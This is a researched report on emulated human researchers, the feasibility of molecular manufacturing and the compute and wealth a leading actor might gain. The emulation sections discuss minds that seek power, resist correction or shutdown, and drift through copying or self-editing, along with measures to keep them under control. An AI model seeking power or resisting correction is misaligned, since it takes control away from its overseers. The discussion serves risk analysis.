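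An emulated researcher might become unreliable even if the scan and the learning rules were perfect, because isolation and odd sensations can disturb even healthy people. If it ran at five times human speed, waiting a day for a human colleague outside the simulation to reply would feel like waiting five days. It would need a simulated body, and perhaps company that runs at the same speed.

#### Copying and editing

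Once emulations make copies, the values common among them could shift even if no individual emulation's values change. At the 2024 workshop that Rao describes, Maria Avramidou argued that successful emulations should start with human values but that selection could change which values last. Suppose 1% of the copies are especially keen to multiply, and their number grows 10% more than the others' in each round of copying. They would be the majority after 49 rounds, which is less than a year if a round takes a week. Avramidou proposes shaping the environment so that emulations do well by cooperating with humans. A simpler safeguard for a small research team is to let only people outside the team decide which emulations get copied.

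Emulated researchers might also want to edit themselves, since they would get more done if they needed less rest or felt less doubt. Each edited version could approve the next change in good faith, but after twenty changes the result might have little in common with the volunteer. Making someone much more intelligent would alter the brain far more than any existing drug does. The team could keep an unedited copy to review every change, though that copy might not understand a much more capable version of itself.

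Human values also don't guarantee safety. Carlsmith argues that the usual reasons to expect an AI to seek power apply about as strongly to minds with human-like motives. People are comfortable living among other humans largely because laws, institutions and other people limit what any one person can do, and history doesn't show that people routinely turn down power when they could take it. Humans also aren't especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down, whereas developers can at least try to train that willingness into an AI.

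How dangerous this is depends on the cost of emulation. Twenty-five emulations with the output of 125 researchers could not overpower anybody without control of other AI systems, but half a million cheap ones might be able to. So the cheap emulations that could transform alignment research would also need much stricter controls.

#### How to keep one reliable

The team could restart each emulation from a saved state every week and pass on only written notes. This would limit drift, though the emulation would lose any understanding it could not put into words. The team could also give the same question to several copies, which would expose random errors but not a flaw they all share.

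It might make more sense to have emulations review research by AI systems than do research themselves. AI systems could produce more conceptual work than living experts have time to read, and fast copies of a trusted expert could examine the most important parts. People would then pay the high price of emulation only for judgement. Living reviewers with AI assistance would still be much cheaper, so using emulations makes sense only if those reviewers cannot keep up.

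Developers can also inspect an AI's internals, and they work hard to shape its motives. Carlsmith accepts that giving an AI good motives may be easier than making an emulation that has them.

### What would people owe an emulated researcher?

80,000 Hours warns that an emulation could be sentient. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. But an accurate emulation would remember a human life, insist that it has feelings and object to mistreatment, for much the same reasons the original would. If it is conscious, forcing it to work would be a form of slavery.

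The volunteer's agreement to the project may not justify making an emulation continue, even though the emulation would remember agreeing. People can change their minds about a job once they know what it is like, and the volunteer could not have known what it is like to be an emulation. Each copy would also have a separate life from the moment it started running, so it is hard to see why one copy's willingness to continue should bind another that wants to stop.

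The safety measures make the problem worse. Keeping an emulation cut off from the world, testing it without its knowledge and deleting it if it drifts would all be serious wrongs if done to a person. Each weekly restart would erase a week of somebody's memories, and there would be about 6,500 restarts over 125 researcher-years. Some volunteers might see a restart as no worse than forgetting a week, while others might think that a person dies every time.

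The first human emulations would probably be flawed, and a flawed one might be in pain or confusion that it could not express. A team might have to run several before it had one that could work. Distillation could require an emulation to go through years more experience just to produce training data. Carlsmith points out that advanced AI labour raises similar ethical questions. The case for moral concern is more direct with an emulation, though, because it copies a being that everyone agrees was conscious.

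Some protections would be affordable. A team could give every copy the right to stop work, contact with friends and a say in whether to make more copies. It could also promise never to delete anyone. Storing a paused emulation's 1.7 million gigabytes would cost about $34,000 a month at $20 per thousand gigabytes, compared with about $29 million a month to keep it running. A researcher who wanted to stop could wait in storage until computing became cheap enough to run them in retirement, if they trusted the machines' future owners to switch them back on.

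## How close is nano-scale manufacturing, and what could AI add?

Nobody has built a molecular factory, or any artificial molecular machine that can build another. By 2026, a Canadian company could bond carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon surface by mechanical motion, and its largest pattern had 18 of them. AI can already steer molecules across a surface and design new proteins. It should help a great deal with designing molecular tools, but less with building the long series of machines needed to get from those tools to a factory.

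### What the name covers

People use "nano-scale manufacturing" to mean chip-making, construction with proteins and DNA, or general-purpose, computer-controlled factories that put molecules in place. The wealth and computing power hoped for in the 2023 proposal mostly depend on these factories.

Chip-makers shine light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive film, then etch the pattern into the silicon. The method is fast because one exposure prints a whole pattern, but it shapes regions of many atoms rather than placing single ones. According to the US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the newest factories then made wires 90 nanometres wide. The council calculated that chip-making would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the smallest features kept halving every five years, although silicon transistors would stop working before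 then. Today's "2-nanometre" chips are much finer than those of 2006, but the name is a marketing label, and most of their repeating features are still tens of nanometres apart.

Proteins and DNA can assemble themselves into larger structures. Chemists make molecules whose shapes fit together, mix them in water and let random motion bring them into contact. The bacterial ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, and can assemble itself in a test tube under the right conditions. Self-assembly makes enormous numbers of copies at once, but only of structures that the parts form naturally.

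The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of general-purpose molecular factories in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In his scheme, machines bring reactive molecules together at chosen positions, so the same equipment could make many products. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) warns against treating every molecular machine as progress towards such a factory. A molecular motor may not be able to build anything, a device that builds one product may not be able to build others, and a factory need not be able to copy itself.

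Company names add to the confusion. Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports on a Californian start-up whose "Matter Compiler" builds small devices directly from code. Its first product is a power switch for data centres with features as small as a few micrometres across. A cube of silicon one micrometre wide contains about 50 billion atoms. Atomic Machines wants to make tiny machines without custom moulds or masks. This could be very useful, but it doesn't require control of single atoms.

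### How a molecular factory would work

The basic step, which Drexler calls mechanosynthesis, uses a tool molecule that holds a small fragment with a free bond. A positioning device presses the fragment against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it forms a new bond. When the device pulls back, the fragment stays on the workpiece if its bond to the tool is the one that breaks. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random and the most reactive parts tend to join, whereas here the device controls which parts meet.

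After use, the tool needs a new fragment. Drexler imagines conveyors carrying parts between workstations, where the smallest devices join molecules into parts and larger devices join those into bigger ones, until the last stage produces something large enough to hold. The whole factory would fit on a desk, with computers controlling every step and no swarm of free-roaming robots. It could also make the parts for another factory.

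Drexler expects such machinery to be fast because smaller parts can move back and forth more often. A part shrunk a million times can move about a million times as often. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* gives the detailed calculations. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's main claims, including more than a million operations per second for each device and a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). The book also claims that a production system could double its own equipment in the same time.

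### The dispute over feasibility

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He argued that a machine would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction site, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that a machine could hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours.

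Their final exchange appeared in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler had compared his devices to enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that engineers could choose molecules and positions that avoid unwanted reactions. He thought errors and worn-out parts were ordinary engineering problems that computer control and spare parts could solve. In the closing letter, Smalley maintained that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that machines could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions.

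The National Research Council's 2006 review sided with neither. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found few experiments on the ideas that mattered most. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could carry out, or how fast, accurate and efficient they would be. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the tools for building these structures didn't exist. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

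#### What the 2026 experiments settle

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since tested the basic step. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current to map the atoms. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which a flat silicon chip moves instead, and upright molecules on the surface below it act as the needles. Each molecule can be used to image the chip and can also react with it.

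In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used tool molecules that each carry a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. They used voltage to remove the cap and to strip two hydrogen atoms from the silicon chip, exposing a reactive site. Then they switched the voltage off and moved the chip towards the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each try and taking an image each time. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, pulling the chip back usually broke the carbon's bond to the tool.

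The team got the structure it intended in 327 of 351 attempts, or 93%. Success ranged from 84% to 97% depending on the step, and was lowest where two four-carbon chains had to fit side by side. Nobody had reported chains with this structure before. The 18-atom pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks, though this was at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

But Smalley's worry about wrong reactions was reasonable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without the protective hydrogen, and it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The team then replaced a single germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened its legs to make a tool for removing silicon, which worked in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut an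 L shape about ten atoms in size and to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step.

These results answer the objections about fat and sticky fingers for at least two reactions. They also show that precise construction doesn't always need water or anything like an enzyme. Smalley's list is still short, since the experiments add one kind of carbon fragment and remove one kind of atom, all on silicon. The evidence comes from one company that hopes to sell the technology and keeps its underlying data private. Its researchers identify the products by comparing microscope images with simulations, and the images alone cannot show exactly how the carbon atoms bond to each other.

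The experiments don't test Drexler's larger claims about speed, complete machines or self-copying. Rintamaki divides the path to a factory into five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. CBN has passed the first and is starting on the second. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate with Smalley but will remain sceptical of the final step until somebody demonstrates it.

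### Moving more atoms, with help from AI

In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory automated a simpler kind of construction. They trained an AI system to drag carbon monoxide molecules across copper with a microscope needle. One network finds the molecules in an image, and a second chooses the voltage, current and speed for each move. The second network first learned from trial moves with random settings, then improved further during use. It received the full reward for a move if the molecule ended within 0.3 nanometres of its target, about the spacing of the copper atoms.

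The system arranged 37 molecules into a pattern that makes electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. This took about 900 moves and 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), or roughly 24 moves per molecule. When molecules repeatedly went the wrong way, probably because the needle had changed shape, a person had to repair the needle. A new needle also required more training data.

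In 1989, IBM researchers took many hours, if not days, to spell out their company's name in 35 atoms, so the Oak Ridge system is not dramatically faster, but it needs much less human labour. Its task is also easier than CBN's, because the molecules only rest on the copper and don't join into a larger structure.

An electron beam can move atoms much faster. In a method MIT News (2026) announced in May, the beam locks onto a column of chromium atoms inside a crystal and pushes it to a new position. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* reports that the team created more than 40,000 defects in about 40 minutes, each one a displaced atom and the gap it left. The crystal was about 13 nanometres thick. The method works at room temperature, and the patterns survive in air. But it only rearranges atoms already in a crystal, and the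 way chromium bonds in this material probably helped. The method could be valuable for quantum devices, but nobody has used it to build a machine part.

| Method | What it does | Largest reported result | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle guided by AI | Slides molecules across copper | 37 molecules in 25 hours | −263 °C |
| Carbon-placing tool | Bonds carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon | 18 carbon atoms | −269 °C |
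| Silicon-removing tool | Pulls atoms out of a silicon surface | About 10 atoms | −196 °C |
| Electron beam | Shifts chromium atoms inside a crystal | Over 40,000 defects in about 40 minutes | Room temperature |

#### Proteins and DNA

Protein and DNA machines are more advanced in some ways, because some already have moving parts. By 2006, researchers had fitted a natural protein motor with a chemical switch, so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again. In 2022, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built a motor from folded DNA that turns in one direction in an alternating electric field. David Baker's group in Seattle designed proteins that assemble into an axle and a ring around it, though they have no engine and turn by random motion. None of these devices can build another machine.

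Self-assembly also becomes less reliable as a structure gains parts. If each part has a 1% chance of being misplaced, a ten-part structure is assembled correctly about 90% of the time, but a 500-part structure less than 1% of the time. Cells deal with this by checking and replacing parts, and engineers would need to do something similar.

Drexler proposed in 1981 that designed proteins could become the first tools for positioning other molecules. These proteins might build stiffer tools, which could work outside water and make harder materials. This route has advantages over positioning molecules with microscopes, because chemists can make vast numbers of identical proteins at once and AI is already good at designing them. But nobody has yet used designed proteins to build stiffer tools, which is the most important step.

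### From 37 molecules to a gram

The Oak Ridge system positioned 37 carbon monoxide molecules, or 74 atoms, in 25 hours. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At that rate, positioning a gram of carbon would take about two billion billion years, or 140 million times the age of the universe. The electron beam, at a thousand atoms a minute, would still take 95 trillion years.

Even at Drexler's speeds, a single machine would be too slow. A device that placed a million atoms every second would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram, so finishing in a day would take about 580 billion devices working at once. *Nanosystems* includes a design for a robot arm of about four million atoms, and 580 billion arms of that size, if made of carbon, would weigh less than a tenth of a milligram in total.

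Building 580 billion devices is possible only if the devices can build each other. Starting from one, their number would have to double about 39 times. If each doubling took 10,000 seconds, as Drexler calculated for a whole production system, this would take about four and a half days. The first device therefore matters far more than later ones, and it is also the hardest to make. At the Oak Ridge rate, positioning the atoms for one arm would take about 150 years, even if the method could build an arm.

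Accuracy is as big a problem as speed. With a 93% success rate, nine carbon pairs in a row would all go on correctly about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand tries. To have an even chance of making a four-million-atom arm with no mistakes, a machine would need an error rate of about one in six million steps. CBN's 163 removals without a failure show only that the tool's failure rate is probably below about 2%.

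A factory could manage with far less accuracy if it tested small blocks and discarded the bad ones. If it built the arm from blocks of a thousand atoms and made one error per thousand steps, about 37% of the blocks would be perfect. The factory would need a quick way to test the blocks and a reliable way to join them, and nobody has demonstrated either at this scale.

### What better prediction could do

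AI could help most with choosing which tools to make. Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* describes a 2006 simulation that took over 100,000 hours of processor time to model a tool placing two carbon atoms on diamond. CBN experimented with a related tool twenty years later, on silicon instead of diamond. A neural network trained on such simulations can often estimate their results with much less computation, so chemists could compare thousands of possible tools before making any.

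CBN's work shows both the value and the limits of calculation. The researchers calculated that replacing germanium with carbon would strengthen the bond between the tool and its fragment from 5.21 to 5.49 electronvolts, a unit of energy. They expected the new tool to keep its fragment and pull silicon out of the surface, and it did so every time.

The carbon-placing tool was harder to predict. When it pulls back, either its bond to the carbon or the carbon's new bond to the silicon can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts respectively, which would slightly favour the carbon staying on the tool. In the experiments, the tool usually left it on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole movement reproduced this result, so better models might predict such outcomes correctly. But when the energies are this close, a small error in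 the calculation can reverse the prediction, so people still have to run the experiment.

Prediction could also reduce the number of failures, which may save more time than faster design. Suppose each attempt at a new tool takes six months, two to design it and four to make and test it, and one design in ten works. On average, success takes ten attempts, or five years. If AI made design instant but the success rate stayed the same, the average would fall to 40 months. If AI also raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to eight months. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever making and testing take most of the time. A laboratory with enough microscopes could shorten the wait further by testing several designs at once.

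During experiments, AI could choose the microscope settings, recognise what has happened to a tool from its images and spot errors early. It might also learn to repair a damaged needle, a task that Narasimha and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to fully automating their system. Full automation would let a laboratory run many microscopes around the clock with a small staff.

Other obstacles need physical work. Measuring rare errors, for example, takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in a thousand steps, researchers would need about 3,000 flawless trials. At one trial a minute, one microscope could finish them in about two days. Showing that the tool fails less than once in six million steps would take about 18 million flawless trials, or about 34 years at the same rate. Researchers could use a simulation to help decide which errors to look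 for, but they couldn't use it to prove that no others exist.

The biggest obstacle is that each generation of tools has to build the next. A perfect blueprint for a molecular factory would not immediately help a laboratory much if it can place only a few dozen atoms. Researchers would need a series of intermediate machines, each simple enough for the previous one to make and capable of making a better one. AI might find a much shorter series than people would, or a way to start from proteins, which chemists can already produce in bulk, but somebody would still have to build and debug every machine.

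Progress may therefore be slow for a long time and then speed up suddenly. Today's microscopes are slow partly because their moving parts are large, according to a comment in Rintamaki's review. A molecular arm wouldn't have that limit, and the first reliable one could do in seconds what now takes years. Until then, even a leading actor with excellent designs would probably spend years on chemistry and microscope work.

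## How much compute and wealth could nano-scale manufacturing give a leading actor?

A mature molecular factory could give a leading actor thousands of times more compute from the same electricity, and possibly far more if the factory could build computers that hardly ever erase data. Predictions would improve much less, because prediction error falls slowly as compute grows. The actor's wealth would depend largely on how quickly the factories could copy themselves, and estimates of the time per copy range from a few hours to about a year.

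### What limits AI compute in late 2026

AI companies cannot buy as many chips as they want. Nearly all advanced chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In June, its chairman, C.C. Wei, described bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream supplies, according to Chen's *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (2026).

The tightest limit on AI computing has shifted from memory and packaging to chip production as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to processors, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output, so more processors alone would not have helped. By May 2026, chip production as a whole was holding back the build-out, and new plants take years to build, according to CNAS's *American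 AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* forecasts pressure on wafers and packaging through 2027 and 2028, and reports that optical components and circuit boards also limit supply.

Power and money are also tight. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. It projects that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of the biggest spenders were on course to be investing more than their operations bring in by the third quarter.

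Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for ten years, quarterly additions would be nearly 10,000 times larger, so a molecular factory that took a decade to build would have to compete with a far larger conventional supply than today's. Josh You doubts that compute at the top AI companies can keep growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

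### Which of these limits would a factory lift?

A factory that could make almost any product would remove most of the manufacturing limits at once. It could produce processors, memory, packaging and circuit boards in one plant, as well as solar panels, batteries and cables. An early factory would do much less. If it could build only simple carbon structures, it might supply better cooling parts while memory remained scarce.

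Cheaper chips alone would give a leading actor only a limited increase in compute. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If the chips were free and nothing else changed, the same budget could run 11 times as many. For a larger increase, the actor would need cheaper electricity or hardware that uses less of it.

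The factory could make solar panels to help supply power. A good panel might yield 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so 100 gigawatts would need about 2,500 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Luxembourg. A large country has that much land, but getting permission to use it might take longer than making the panels.

### How much computing can a joule buy?

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must release heat. The minimum for one bit is

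*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit arithmetic operation, from the figures that Ho and colleagues give.

One operation involves many small logical steps, most of which discard information. If it erases 1,000 to 10,000 bits, it must use at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The same power could then support at most about 24,000 to 240,000 times as much arithmetic as it does with H100s.

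Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's best efficiency, that many operations would use 97 gigawatt-hours of energy. At the less favourable end of Landauer's limit, they would use about 4 megawatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in five months.

No practical computer that erases data would get that close. Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, which would cut the possible gain to between 240-fold and 24,000-fold. For conventional chips, their central estimate is only about 207-fold, partly because charging the wires between transistors uses so much energy. Epoch AI reports that chip efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, ordinary engineering could achieve the whole 207-fold gain in about 21 years.

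The estimate of 207 excludes engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotube wiring, which a molecular factory might make. It also excludes computers that avoid erasing data, which could bring much larger gains.

### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, and the information about which one is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, the Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs, and swaps two of the values if the third is 1. Applying the gate again restores the original values.

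A long calculation would still fill the memory with intermediate results. Landauer thought the computer would eventually have to erase them, but his colleague Charles Bennett showed that it could instead copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state. This takes more steps and memory, but only the answer ever needs erasing.

Frank (2018) argues in *Back to the Future* that reversible computing is the only way to keep improving efficiency indefinitely, and that any technology that erases data will be at best modestly better than the last conventional chips. By that argument, a factory whose only advance was smaller transistors would soon reach much the same limit. Frank knows of no physical law against reversible computers but considers them very hard to engineer. Funders also had little reason to support an alternative in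 the 1990s and 2000s, because conventional chips were improving so fast.

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a design for a reversible mechanical computer made of stiff links that turn on joints. A link's position represents 0 or 1. Some links form a "lock", in which moving one half stops the other from moving. Others form a "balance", which passes a push on to whichever side is free. Combinations of the two can perform any logical operation and store data.

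In the molecular version, each joint is a single chemical bond, and one lock would contain 120,695 atoms. Merkle and colleagues calculate that at 100 million cycles a second, friction would dissipate about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per joint and roughly ten times that for the whole lock. If an arithmetic operation took 10,000 lock movements, it would use about three billion times less energy than on an H100.

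A gram of these locks could do as much arithmetic as 5.6 million H100s while losing just over one watt to friction in the joints. But if each movement erased one bit, the same gram would release about 160 kilowatts of heat. Nearly all the advantage therefore depends on the computer being reversible.

It also depends on hardware being cheap. Locks lose less energy to friction when they move more slowly, so ten times as many locks running at a tenth of the speed would do the same work for a tenth of the energy. Nobody would do this with H100s, which cost ten times as much as the electricity they use, but it could be the obvious choice if molecular manufacturing made hardware cheap enough.

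Merkle and colleagues had no working system when they revised their paper in 2019. Their friction figure comes from an analysis of a small part of the lock, and friction could rise when many joints sit close together. The computer would also need a clock that pushes the links and recovers most of the energy afterwards. According to *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022), nanoscale springs are unlikely to recover the energy of moving parts very efficiently, and it is better to use gates whose parts carry little more energy than random heat would give them. All of these designs are far beyond what anyone can build today.

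Drexler's older design is less efficient but includes more of the parts of a complete computer. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes it as a cube 400 nanometres wide that contains a million mechanical gates and uses 60 billionths of a watt. A cubic centimetre packed with these machines would release about a megawatt of heat, so engineers would have to spread them out and pump coolant between them.

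The table treats one operation of Drexler's computer as equal to one on an H100, which is generous.

| Hardware | Joules per operation | Compute from the same power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Best conventional chip, central estimate | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 207 |
| Drexler's mechanical computer | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 14,000 |
| Landauer's minimum, erasing 1,000 to 10,000 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 24,000 to 240,000 |
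| Molecular locks, joint friction only | 2.4 × 10⁻²² | 3 billion |

### Machines that copy themselves

Twenty doublings multiply output by about a million. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years, according to Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, so at that rate a millionfold increase would take about 300 years. If output doubled every week, the same increase would take 20 weeks.

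Forethought, a research organisation, calls very rapid growth of this kind an "industrial explosion". In an interview with Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder estimates that an economy with free labour could double in about a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. They also discuss the case for output doubling every week. If the phases come in that order, a leading actor might have enormous robot factories before it has a molecular factory.

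Some critics think such estimates are too cautious. They argue that forecasters shouldn't treat the fastest-breeding organisms as a speed limit, because evolution had no particular reason to find the fastest possible design. They also object to the assumption that workers differ only moderately in skill. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output far more than Forethought's researchers expect.

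There is a stronger case that the estimates are too fast. Input-output tables describe industry at its present size, with its present mines and ores, and free labour wouldn't speed up steps such as the setting of concrete. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes, but they do so when supplied with a rich broth. A molecular factory would likewise need purified chemicals, and the equipment that makes those chemicals would have to multiply too.

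Energy sets a firmer limit on how fast a factory could double. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) assumes that forming each chemical bond releases as much energy as the bond holds. This gives about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom, or 56 million joules per kilogram. To double in the 10,000 seconds that Drexler calculated, a factory would need at least 5.6 kilowatts per kilogram of its weight. That much power is easy to supply to a one-kilogram factory, but after twenty doublings the factory would weigh about 1,000 tonnes and need at least 5.6 gigawatts.

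From then on, it would probably have to build its own power supply. If a square metre of solar panel and the machinery it powers weighed a kilogram in total, the panel would take about 16 days to collect the energy to build another set. Lighter equipment would shorten this time, while waste and the energy needed to purify materials would lengthen it.

The next table compares doubling times. The last column shows how much larger one actor's industry would be than that of an equal rival who started six months later.

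| Doubling time | Basis | Time to grow a millionfold | Lead from a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | World economy today | 300 years | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | Ordinary industry with free labour | 20 years | 1.4 times |
| 16 days | Solar-powered factory described above | 11 months | 2,700 times |
| 1 week | Fast case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 20 weeks | 67 million times |
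| 10,000 seconds | Drexler's calculation | 2.3 days | Growth would hit its limits before the rival started |

Actual growth would stop well short of the largest numbers. If AI data centres use 40 gigawatts today, a millionfold increase in their power use would take almost a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### How rich would the owner become?

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of carbon product would cost about $1.60. If real machines came close to that minimum and the raw materials were cheap, their owner could make advanced computers for a few dollars a kilogram and sell them for far more.

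The profits from nano-scale manufacturing would be huge at first but would not grow in proportion to output. If its owner captured all of today's spending on AI chips and data centres, it would take in around $1 trillion a year. Selling a thousand times as much hardware would push the price down steeply, so the owner's income might rise or fall. An owner that wanted compute for its own models could avoid the price drop by selling little of the hardware and keeping the rest.

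Manufacturing is roughly a sixth of world output, so if nano-scale manufacturing made every existing product free, buyers would directly save about that share. They would still pay for land, medical care and most other services. The larger gains would come from new products, especially robots that could perform those services. Much of that wealth would depend on the AI controlling the robots, and rivals might also have such AI.

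### From compute to better predictions

A language model's prediction error falls fairly regularly as developers train it with more compute. Some error is unavoidable, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The rest falls roughly as

avoidable error ∝ *C*⁻ᵃ

where *C* is the training compute and *a* is a small number. Take 0.15 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes only 29% of the avoidable error, and each halving takes about 100 times more. An increase of 24,000 to 240,000 times, the most that Landauer's limit allowed in the earlier example, would leave 16% to 22% of the avoidable error. If *a* were 0.05, more than half would remain.

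These percentages can make the gain look too small. A plausible design and a working one may differ by only a few words, so a slight improvement in average prediction can matter a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, an increase of 24,000 to 240,000 times equals about six to eight years of growth. The low end is not much more than the growth since 2020. Over that period, language models went from writing uneven paragraphs to proving famous conjectures, though better training methods also contributed a lot.

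A leading actor that got all this at once would have a considerable advantage. It would also have a model further beyond the human limit, and nobody knows how to make such a model safe.

The actor could instead use the compute to run more copies of its existing model, or to let each copy reason for longer. The number of copies grows in proportion to compute, but what they accomplish does not, for much the same reasons that limit teams of emulated researchers.

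#### Data and experiments

Bigger models also need more data, as the AI policy expert Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Developers commonly increase model size and data together, so each grows with the square root of compute. With 240,000 times the compute, they would want about 490 times the data. A developer that now trains on 40 trillion tokens would need nearly 20 quadrillion, about as much text as if every person alive wrote 18 novels.

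Developers can reuse text, generate more of it with AI, or add images and video. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own practice problems and check the answers. None of this provides new observations of the world. Past some point, a model with more compute would mostly get better at working out what the existing data implies.

A molecular factory could make microscopes, sensors and laboratory robots in huge numbers. This may be more valuable than making chips, at least for sciences that are short of measurements. Experiments that have to wait for cells to grow would still take just as long.

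Better measurement also has diminishing returns for some predictions. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by at most about 20 days, even with unlimited compute.

### How long would one actor stay ahead?

The leading actor might lose its lead before its first factory worked, because building the factory would probably take years and a rival with an equally good predictive model could ask it for a design too. The leading actor's laboratory skill would be a more durable advantage, because it can't be fully conveyed in a document.

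Once the factories could copy themselves, the value of a head start would depend on how quickly they doubled. A six-month head start is worth little if they double every year, but it could be decisive if they double every 16 days. If two competitors grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. But the leader would run short of land or power first, and the rival could then catch up unless the leader had used its advantage to stop it.

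Theft would be a bigger problem with nano-scale manufacturing than it is with chips. Governments can restrict AI hardware today because few companies make the essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest features. China is short of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in the country.

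Those smuggled chips could not make more chips, but a stolen gram of self-copying machinery could become a tonne after twenty doublings, so fast copying would help the thief as well as the leader. The leader could reduce this risk by building factories that stop working without instructions from a central computer, though a capable rival might work out how to replace the instructions.

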